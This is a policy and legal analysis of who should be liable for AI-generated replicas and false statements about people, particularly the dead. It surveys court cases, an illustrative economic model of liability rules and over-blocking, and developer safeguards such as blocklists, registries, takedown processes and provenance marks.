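A Chinese court has held an AI developer liable for a replica of a person's voice. A voice-over artist surnamed Yin sued five companies after finding an AI copy of her voice in online audiobooks. According to China Daily's *SPC upholds voice rights, curbs AI misuse* (2025), a cultural media company had passed her recordings to a software developer, which trained a product on them. In April 2024 the Beijing Internet Court held that both companies had infringed her right to her voice and ordered them to pay 250,000 yuan.

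The developer lost even though it had got the recordings from the company that owned their copyright, because owning a recording does not include a right to clone the speaker's voice. That reasoning would matter to the children of a dead singer whose record label licenses his old tapes to an AI company. They would still have to show that article 994 of the Civil Code covers his voice, although the article does not mention voices.

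The developer in Yin's case had made a product from one woman's voice. The Supreme People's Court's September 2026 guidance is more cautious about holding developers of general-purpose models liable. It makes ordinary fault the rule for harm caused by AI, so the claimant has to prove that the company was to blame. Zhao explains that the court wanted to avoid excessive liability while the industry is young. Judges should consider how autonomous and transparent the system is, its risks, what the company did to prevent harm, and how far each party could foresee and control those risks.

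A provider is normally liable only if it ignores a notice, but relatives could use this list of factors to argue that a company that released a face-swapping tool without safeguards was at fault before anyone complained. That could be hard to prove. The guidance lets judges require a developer to produce its training records, but Zhao reports that rule only for copyright disputes, so relatives have less access to evidence than copyright owners do. These rules may change fairly soon. According to the Supreme People's Court Monitor (2026), a blog on the court's work, the court chose a policy document because a formal interpretation takes longer to draft and is meant to last.

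### Invented crimes

Several people have sued AI companies over statements much like the one about the bookkeeper.

| Case | What the output stated | Latest reported step |
|---|---|---|
| *Walters v. OpenAI*, Georgia | A radio host stood accused of embezzling from a nonprofit | OpenAI won, May 2025 |
| Wolf River's suit against Google, Minnesota | A solar company faced a lawsuit from the attorney general | Returned to state court, January 2026 |
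| Publishers' suit against Google, Munich | False claims about two publishing companies | Injunction, May 2026; Google said it would appeal |
| *Starbuck v. Google*, Delaware | An activist faced sexual assault accusations | Claims allowed to proceed, July 2026 |
| *Keene v. Google*, Illinois | A former FBI operative was serving life for murder | Part allowed to proceed; new complaint, October 2026 |

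Mark Walters lost partly because the journalist who received the false answer did not believe it, PPC Land (2025) reports. In James Keene's case, Google similarly argues that its disclaimers mean ordinary users would not take its AI search summaries as fact (Law360's *Google* (2026)). The bookkeeper's neighbour is a fair counterexample, because he believed the chatbot and repeated what it told him. A Munich court took the opposite view to Google's, treating the AI summary as a self-contained statement and finding that nothing in it warned the reader that it might be unreliable, according to Connor, a journalist at the German broadcaster DW.

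The German ruling is the most useful to a widow, because the court held Google directly responsible for the summary (PPC Land (2026)). If the ruling is upheld on appeal, she could sue the developer over a false account of her spouse's life, but she would still have no prospect of compensation.

In the United States, the bookkeeper would have had a decent claim if he had lived. As a private person, he would generally have needed to show only carelessness. Robby Starbuck, the activist in the Delaware case, has to prove that Google knew the statements were false or recklessly ignored the possibility. His theory relies in part on what the chatbot allegedly revealed about Google, which *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) calls "sensational". The judge also let Starbuck's claims for emotional distress proceed (Fox News, *Conservative activist Robby Starbuck notches major legal win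 against Google*, 2026), but those statements were about Starbuck himself, whereas the statement distressing the bookkeeper's widow is about her husband.

These suits also cast doubt on whether complaining to a developer will stop its model from repeating a false claim. Keene alleges that Google's summaries went on calling him a convict until at least late September 2026, long after he had told the company they were wrong (Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026)). Google said it had quickly fixed the error about Wolf River, yet a search in November 2025 still produced it. Stopping a model from repeating a claim is harder than deleting a video from a platform, because the model can word the claim in many ways.

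### Control, knowledge and money

The general case for making developers pay is that they control what their models produce, know how people misuse them, and can afford to compensate victims. All three points are roughly true of a large company that runs its own model, but they are much weaker for developers of open-weight models, who publish the trained parameters so that anyone can download and run them.

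xAI's handling of Grok is good evidence that a developer can control a model it runs itself. *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok* (Ticong, 2026) reports that xAI told the Minnesota court it would suspend features for users in the state, and that it had changed Grok there before the September ruling. A company that can do this for one state can do it for all of them. The developer of an open-weight model loses this control once people have copies, and some of them will retrain the model to remove its refusals. A court could ask whether the developer was careless to release a model that readily undresses people in photographs, but it could not sensibly blame the developer for failing to act on a widower's letter two years later.

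Uploaded photographs also weaken a developer's control. A blocklist of famous names does not protect a woman who died in a road accident last month, and the company cannot tell from her photograph that she is dead. But it can refuse to generate a nude image of her without knowing who she is. Refusing such requests for every photograph of a real person would have prevented the colleague's picture, though it would also turn away the few adults who want such pictures of themselves. No rule that simple would have stopped the Crecente profile, because a company cannot tell from a yearbook photograph and a name whether a father or a stranger supplied them.

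Knowledge raises the same difficulty. Every developer of an image model now knows that some users will make sexual pictures of people without their consent, but this general awareness is enough for few of the claims open to relatives, and the statutes on tools mostly avoid the issue by making liability depend on purpose. The lawyer Jess Miers told Reason that it is hard to justify liability when a company has put reasonable safeguards in place and "the user deliberately circumvents them". This argument is persuasive when a user has worked to trick a model, but it doesn't help a company whose product removed someone's clothes in a picture on the first request.

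Ability to pay is the weakest reason for holding developers liable. SpaceX could easily afford to compensate every family in this report, but wealth does not make a company responsible, and some open-weight models come from universities or volunteers who earn nothing from them. The EU directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into its own product is liable for that product. If the colleague paid for an app, the husband could therefore sue a company even if the model inside the app was free. If the colleague ran the model on his own computer, the husband could probably sue only the colleague.

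## How the choice of defendant changes developers' safeguards

A lawsuit compensates a family only after someone has made the content, but the prospect of paying damages can change what companies build beforehand. Economists judge liability rules mainly by that effect.

### The cheapest preventer

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that accident law should minimise the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. One way to do this is to make whoever can prevent a harm most cheaply pay for the harm, which gives them a reason to prevent it.

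In the sexual-image case, the former colleague could most easily have prevented the harm, by not using the dead woman's photograph. But liability influences only people who expect to pay. In 1986 the economist Steven Shavell described the "judgment proof" problem: someone who cannot afford to pay for a harm has too little reason to avoid causing it. An anonymous user who doesn't expect to be identified is in much the same position, even if they are rich. Liability then has to fall on whoever could next most easily prevent the harm and would respond to the prospect of paying for it.

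Who can best prevent the harm depends on the content. A developer can refuse to undress people in photographs without knowing who they are. It cannot tell whether Robin Williams's right holder would welcome a clip of him on a park bench, but the right holder can say so in one letter. Only the developer could have prevented the false claim that the bookkeeper was convicted of embezzlement, since the neighbour just asked a question. In 1972 Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff proposed placing liability on the party best able to compare the harm with the cost of avoiding it and to act on the result. That usually describes a company that runs its own model and receives the requests and complaints, but it does not describe someone who released an open-weight model two years ago.

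Legislators also have to choose a standard of liability. Under fault-based liability, which American lawyers call negligence, a company pays only if it took less than reasonable care, while under strict liability it pays for the harm its product causes no matter how careful it was. American judges often explain reasonable care with a formula from a 1947 opinion by Judge Learned Hand, in which a precaution is reasonable if it costs less than the harm it can be expected to prevent.

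### An illustrative model

The numbers in this example are invented. A company runs a video generator and the app where people share the results. Each year users make 100 harmful clips of dead people, and each clip causes relatives a $10,000 loss, the same as California's minimum award for a replica.

The company could install a filter for $190,000 a year. It would stop 80 of the 100 clips but also block 500 lawful ones. Each lawful clip blocked costs the company $20 in lost business and costs the person who wanted to make it $200. The filter's total cost is therefore $200,000 to the company and $300,000 to everyone, including the company. Relatives complain or sue over 30 clips in every 100. The example leaves out legal fees.

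If only users are liable, the company owes nothing whether or not it has a filter, so it does not buy one. In the model, users are anonymous and the threat of a lawsuit deters none of them.

Under notice and takedown, the company receives 30 complaints and spends $100 on each. By the time it removes a clip, 60 per cent of the harm has already happened, so each removal saves the family $4,000. The families still lose $880,000 in total. The company spends $3,000 and has no reason to spend $200,000.

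A court applying negligence would compare the filter's full cost of $300,000 with the $800,000 of harm it prevents, and find the company careless for not using it. The company would then owe damages for the clips the filter would have stopped. Relatives sue over 24 of those 80 clips, so the damages come to $240,000. Installing the filter is cheaper, and a company that installs it owes nothing for the 20 clips that still get through.

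Under strict liability, the company owes $300,000 without the filter. With it, the company pays $200,000 plus $60,000 for six successful claims, so it installs the filter. But suppose a stricter setting costs nothing extra to run, stops ten more harmful clips and blocks another 1,000 lawful ones. The company switches to that setting because it loses $20,000 in business but avoids three claims worth $30,000 in total, even though its users lose $200,000.

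| Rule | What the company does | Cost to the company | Harmful clips made | Lawful clips blocked | Cost to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only users pay | Nothing | $0 | 100 | 0 | $1,000,000 |
| Notice and takedown | Removes 30 clips after complaints | $3,000 | 100 | 0 | $883,000 |
| Negligence | Installs the filter | $200,000 | 20 | 500 | $500,000 |
| Strict liability | Installs it on the stricter setting | $250,000 | 10 | 1,500 | $620,000 |

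The last column leaves out damages, which move money from the company to the families without changing the total.

Negligence works best here, but the result depends heavily on how many families sue. If relatives sued over 20 of every 100 clips, the filter would cost the company more than it saved under either standard, so the company would not use it. The real share is probably lower, because most relatives of people who were not famous have no claim. Larger awards can make up for this. If only a tenth of the families sued, awards of $30,000 each would restore the company's incentive to use the filter under negligence.

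### Where over-blocking begins

In the model, each lawful clip blocked costs $220 in total and each harmful clip costs $10,000, so blocking is worthwhile if the filter blocks at most about 45 lawful clips for each harmful one it stops. The basic setting blocks about six, and the stricter setting blocks 100 for each additional harmful clip it stops.

A harmful clip costs a strictly liable company $3,000 on average, because only three families in ten sue, and blocking a lawful clip costs it $20. The company therefore gains from blocking up to 150 lawful clips to stop one harmful clip. Over-blocking begins at 45, so between 45 and 150 the company saves money at its users' expense. Awards of $25,000, the NO FAKES bill's minimum for most companies, would raise the upper limit to 375.

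Negligence avoids this only if judges count the value of the lawful clips that the stricter setting would block. A judge who compared only the company's $20,000 with the families' $100,000 would find the company negligent for rejecting that setting. The value of a lawful clip is also the least reliable number in the model, because a good satire of a dead president is worth something to everyone who watches it, and no one goes to court to claim that loss when the clip is blocked.

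OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), a safety document released with the model, reports that its safeguards blocked 98.4 per cent of unsafe sexual content using a person's likeness and wrongly blocked 2.4 per cent of harmless content in the same category. If one request in a thousand were harmful, a filter with those rates would block about 24 lawful requests for each harmful one it blocked. If one in ten thousand were harmful, it would block about 244. OpenAI measured the rates with prompts that testers had written to probe the system, so the filter may do better on everyday requests. The table of results has no row for depictions of the dead.

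The best evidence about mistakes in notice and takedown comes from American copyright law, which since 1998 has protected hosts that remove material on request. In *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016), Jennifer Urban, Joe Karaganis and Brianna Schofield examined a random sample from more than 108 million requests, most of them to Google's search engine. About one request in 25 targeted material that did not match the work the sender claimed to own. Another 28 per cent were of questionable validity, for example because the material might have been fair use.

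Automated systems working for large companies sent most of those requests. Grieving relatives are more like the individuals and small businesses that complained to Google's image search. About 70 per cent of those complaints raised serious questions, though the share was a little over a third when the researchers left out one prolific sender. Some senders also misuse notices. An earlier study by Urban and Laura Quilter found that more than half of the notices asking Google to remove links came from businesses complaining about apparent competitors.

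These studies examined the notices, so they provide less evidence of how readily hosts comply with a bad one. In 2004 Sjoera Nas, of the Dutch digital-rights group Bits of Freedom, posted an 1871 text by the writer Multatuli with ten internet providers. She then complained in the name of an invented society that claimed the copyright, and seven of the providers removed the text.

Relatives would probably make different mistakes from copyright owners. A daughter seldom misidentifies her father's face, so mistaken identifications should be rarer. But whether a clip is satire is as hard to judge as fair use, and she has reason to judge it harshly. The host has little reason to correct her. In the model, a host that keeps a clip up after a complaint gains $20 and risks $10,000, so it should remove anything with more than a 0.2 per cent chance of being unlawful.

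### Refusing names, faces and voices

The simplest safeguard is a list of names that the service blocks in prompts. It stops casual users who type a famous name, but a user can get around it by describing the person, and the list covers only people the company thought to include. TechCrunch, a technology news site, found that Sora 2 would not generate the former president Jimmy Carter or Michael Jackson but did generate Robin Williams.

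Blocklists also work badly against persistent users. The technology site Futurism found at least four public imitations of the dead teenager Sewell Setzer on Character.AI, each made by a different user with some variation on his name or likeness. The company told Nolan (2025, *A mother suing Google and a chatbot site over her son's suicide*) that users create hundreds of thousands of new characters every day and that it constantly adds to its blocklist.

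A developer can add a private person's name to its blocklist after the first complaint. Loh reported that Drew Crecente asked for this when he found a chatbot of his daughter Jennifer, so that nobody could make another. Blocking her name would have prevented a repeat, but not the chatbot he had already found. The entry would also block any living person with the same name.

Face matching converts a face into a list of numbers and compares it with stored faces, and voice matching does the same with speech. Matching can catch a user who avoids the name or uploads a photograph. To protect a woman who is not famous, however, her family would have to give pictures of her to a company whose product might hurt them, and do so before anyone had misused her likeness. Matching also makes mistakes, so a service might refuse to make videos of a man because he looks very like his dead father.

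If a dead man's brother asks a company to block AI-generated images of the man's face, the block stops strangers, but it also stops the man's widow, who wants a memorial film. The company can refuse everyone, which favours the brother, or make an exception for the widow, which favours her.

Companies normally run name and face filters on their own computers, so someone who downloads an open-weight model can leave them out. Chatbots of the late Chinese education adviser Zhang Xuefeng took even less work to make. They used "skills", which Shi and DiFranzo describe as reusable packages of instructions and reference material that users add to a general-purpose AI system. The system's developer may not know that anyone has packaged Zhang's advice as a skill.

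### Registries and waiting periods

A consent registry would record, during a person's life, whether others may make replicas of them after death. Companies would follow the dead person's own word, so disagreement among relatives would matter much less. Harbinja, Edwards and McVey (2023), in *Governing ghostbots*, present the "do not bot me" idea as an enforceable clause in wills, which a registry could make visible to developers. They also describe a documentary in which an artificial voice spoke words that the late television chef Anthony Bourdain had never recorded. The director and Bourdain's wife, his literary executor, disagreed about whether anyone had given permission, a question that a registry entry would have answered.

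Most people will never register, so the default for unregistered people matters more than the registry itself. If the default forbids depiction, a film-maker cannot depict a medieval king, but if it allows depiction, the woman in the road accident has no protection. A sensible registry would need different defaults for historical figures and for private people who died recently, and the developer would have to work out which group a face belonged to.

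Companies have mostly relied on the user's word instead. OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026) explained that users could upload photographs of people after attesting that those people had consented. The former colleague would have attested to this. Nobody, not even a widow making a memorial film, can truthfully do so for a dead person who never considered the question. OpenAI also applied stricter filters to videos made from these photographs, which would have protected better against the sexual picture than the attestation. According to ConductAtlas, which tracks changes in companies' terms, OpenAI's October 2026 terms for a new voice feature again made users responsible for getting express consent.

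Services built to recreate the dead do much the same. *Beloved Afterlives* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examined the public pages of 93 services, including memorial sites, avatars of the dead, pet memorials and voice-cloning tools. Fifty-three relied on the uploader's assertion about the person represented, and another 12 were unclear. The researchers did not test the services, so some may have controls they do not publish.

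A waiting period would bar replicas of anyone who had died within, for example, the past ten years. It suits laws such as Germany's, which protect relatives most strongly soon after a death. Services that enforced it would have blocked the chatbots of Zhang Xuefeng, since one developer wrote in a post that sixteen days had passed since his death. But the company needs to know that the person has died. Users made pictures of Renée Good on the day she was killed, before any model's training data could have included her death, and a private person's death may never appear on a list that developers consult. A ten-year period would also not have covered Jennifer Crecente, who had been dead for eighteen years.

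A company can enforce a waiting period after a death without relying on anyone's statements, as long as it allows no exceptions. But families are among the main customers for replicas of people who died recently, so a strict waiting period would block many replicas that families want. If the company lets family members waive the period, it has to decide whose wishes to follow when relatives disagree.

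OpenAI adopted something like a waiting period. In Axios' *OpenAI's Sora deepfakes of Robin Williams, George Carlin spark outrage* (2025), the company said that representatives of "recently deceased" public figures could ask it to keep their likeness out of Sora's cameos. It did not define "recently". TechCrunch's results do not fit any cut-off date, because Sora depicted Williams but refused to depict Jackson, who died before him, and Carter, who died after him.

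### Complaints by relatives

A company can let relatives report content and verify their identity, for example with a death certificate and proof of kinship. This helps families of people who were never famous, because the developer doesn't need to have heard of the dead person. But it does nothing about content the relatives haven't found, or about what happens before they find it. A counter on Jennifer Crecente's profile showed at least 69 chats by the time her father saw it.

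Her father, Drew Crecente, used Character.AI's support form and received an automated reply with a case number. The company removed the profile within an hour and a half of a post on X by his brother Brian, who had almost 31,000 followers there. Removal could otherwise take as long as a week, according to The Verge's *The problem with custom AI chatbots* (2024), which summarised a *Wired* report. Drew told Loh that he was angry on behalf of people who "might not have a brother who has a background as a journalist".

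Few services explain how an outsider can object. In Shi and DiFranzo's audit, 11 of the 93 services described a clear process for impersonation or takedown. Fifty-two offered a generic report form, 12 gave only an email address, and 18 showed no way to object. A company that nobody can sue has little reason to spend money on building such a process.

Liability also affects whose requests a company accepts. A developer that is liable to the right holder will accept the right holder's requests, and OpenAI's policy of accepting requests from "authorized representatives or estate owners" follows that pattern. Zelda Williams may not qualify if her father's foundation holds his rights. Where any close relative can sue, as in China, a company will usually comply with whichever relative objects, because a relative who wanted the replica can't sue the company for refusing to make it.

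That in effect gives every relative a veto, which is harsh on a widow who keeps a replica of her husband privately on her tablet. Shi and DiFranzo suggest letting affected people ask for notice, review, correction or selective removal without giving each of them an equal veto. A company could take a disputed replica out of public view and leave a private copy alone. This would be a small burden, and it fits the injury in most of the cases, where strangers saw or used the content.

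### Provenance marks

Provenance marks record that a file came from an AI system. Sora videos carried hidden metadata in an industry format called C2PA, and many had a moving watermark. Such marks help viewers who would otherwise believe a clip but, like the labels that EU and Chinese law require, do little for a daughter who already knows the clip is fake. Developers like these marks partly because they can apply them without having to take a relative's word.

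Watermarks and metadata can also help identify the person responsible. OpenAI wrote that many Sora watermarks included the creator's name, and that its search tools could trace a video back to Sora with high accuracy. A family that starts with a name can avoid months of subpoenas, which makes claims against users more realistic. But users can crop a watermark, ordinary copying often strips metadata, and someone running an open-weight model can switch off marking.

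### What OpenAI changed

In Sora 2's system card, OpenAI promised at launch to block videos of public figures made from text prompts, and videos of real people who had not consented. In practice, it applied this to the living but not the dead. The journalist Niamh Rowe attributed OpenAI's caution about living people to legal risk, since they can sue for libel or over the use of their likeness. This is probably the clearest effect of the law on any of Sora's safeguards.

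Copyright owners fared better than families of dead public figures. Within days of the launch, while those families were still complaining, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that rights holders would be able to opt in (Michigan Public, 2025). The company then accepted requests from representatives of the recently dead and, after the King pause, from the estates of other historical figures. No Film School's *Sora 2 Bans Celebrity Deepfakes After SAG, Bryan Cranston Complaints* noted that it was unclear what protected public figures who had no representatives.

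The actor Bryan Cranston, who is alive and had not agreed to appear in Sora videos, also complained, as did the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. MacRumors' *OpenAI Strengthens Sora Protections Following Celebrity Deepfake Concerns* (2025) reported that OpenAI had tightened its controls on likeness and voice and promised to answer complaints "expeditiously". By March 2026, OpenAI had described measures to block depictions of public figures except those who had set up their own likeness in the app, with no exception for the dead.

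The next day OpenAI announced that it was closing Sora. The app shut on 26 April 2026, and OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gave 24 September as the date outside developers would lose access. Closing Sora stopped new clips but did not remove copies on other services. Field (2026) reports in *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator* that civil society groups complained that people already harmed had no redress.

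The reported reasons for Sora's closure are mainly commercial, so it should not be credited to lawsuits. Tangermann, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI wanted the computing power for its coding and business products. The Decoder, drawing on the same newspaper, reports that Sora cost about a million dollars a day and that its users fell from about one million to around 500,000. MacRumors' *OpenAI Discontinuing Sora AI Video App* (2026) adds that the safeguards reduced interest in the app. If so, the model's figure of $20 in costs to the company per blocked clip may be too low, and a real developer would resist filters more strongly. But the novelty was also wearing off, and nobody has separated the two effects.

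### Law, publicity and licensing deals

It is unclear whether the King pause was a victory for his family's legal rights or a response to public criticism. King's estate could invoke an inheritable right of publicity, which Georgia, where he lived, recognised in 1982 in a case about plastic busts of him. His famous daughter was also complaining in the press.

The causes are easier to separate in other cases. Crecente had almost no legal claim against Character.AI, and his private complaint got an automated reply. The company removed the chatbot after his brother posted about it publicly, which suggests that publicity led to the removal, together with the company's existing rule against impersonation. By contrast, Character.AI removed chatbots based on Disney's characters after Disney sent a lawyer's letter alleging copyright infringement and damage to its brand, according to the OECD's *Disney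 Forces Character.AI to Remove Infringing Chatbots After Reports of Harm* (2025).

Lawsuits over deaths seem to have changed Character.AI's product. In October 2025 the company announced that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. Bloomberg's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) notes that this followed a growing number of lawsuits by families. Regulators and journalists were also pressing the company, so the suits were not the only cause. But barring all minors from these conversations is a much larger step than deleting one profile, and the company took it where parents could claim substantial damages for harm to their children.

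The prospect of a business deal can also make a company careful. Disney agreed to license characters such as Mickey Mouse for use in Sora and to take a $1 billion stake in OpenAI, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026). A company hoping for deals of that size has a strong reason to respect copyright owners. The estates of famous people can also offer licences, but an unknown woman's family has nothing comparable to license.

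Companies under the same law have also behaved differently, which limits how much the law can explain. *Dead Men Tell No Tales* (van Kempen, Jarin and Georgiou, 2025) tested how two chatbots handled requests about dead people. ChatGPT declined to impersonate them, while Replika, a companion app, agreed and also disclosed sensitive personal and financial information. The test was small and preliminary, but the difference makes commercial sense because imitating a particular person is much closer to what a companion app sells.

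Public demand can instead lead developers to weaken safeguards. Harbinja and colleagues note that the developers of the image generators Stable Diffusion and DALL-E 2 originally banned pictures of real people, mainly to prevent sexual abuse and blackmail, and later relaxed the ban because users wanted them to. Neither company had to pay the people the ban had protected.

### Users who go elsewhere

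In 2021 OpenAI temporarily cut off Project December, a service that let people build chatbots of anyone, from its GPT-3 model because it objected to bots that imitated real people without explicit consent. According to *The Making of Digital Ghosts* (Spitale and Germani, 2025), Project December later moved to its own models and still invites customers to "simulate the dead" for a small fee.

The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) found the same shift among users of companion chatbots. As the large platforms tightened their rules, people they had banned turned to small apps with weak age checks, many of them one-person operations. One developer in Paris built his in three weeks. A user who wants a replica of a dead person has the same alternatives, though the investigation was not about such replicas.

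Shavell's judgment-proof problem applies to developers as well as users. Strict liability might make a large company refuse almost every replica, while a developer with no assets carries on as before. Liability for large companies would still prevent some replicas. Most of the people who made Sora clips of dead celebrities were amusing themselves with a free and popular app, and many would not have looked for another one if it had refused, though a user with a grudge would have.
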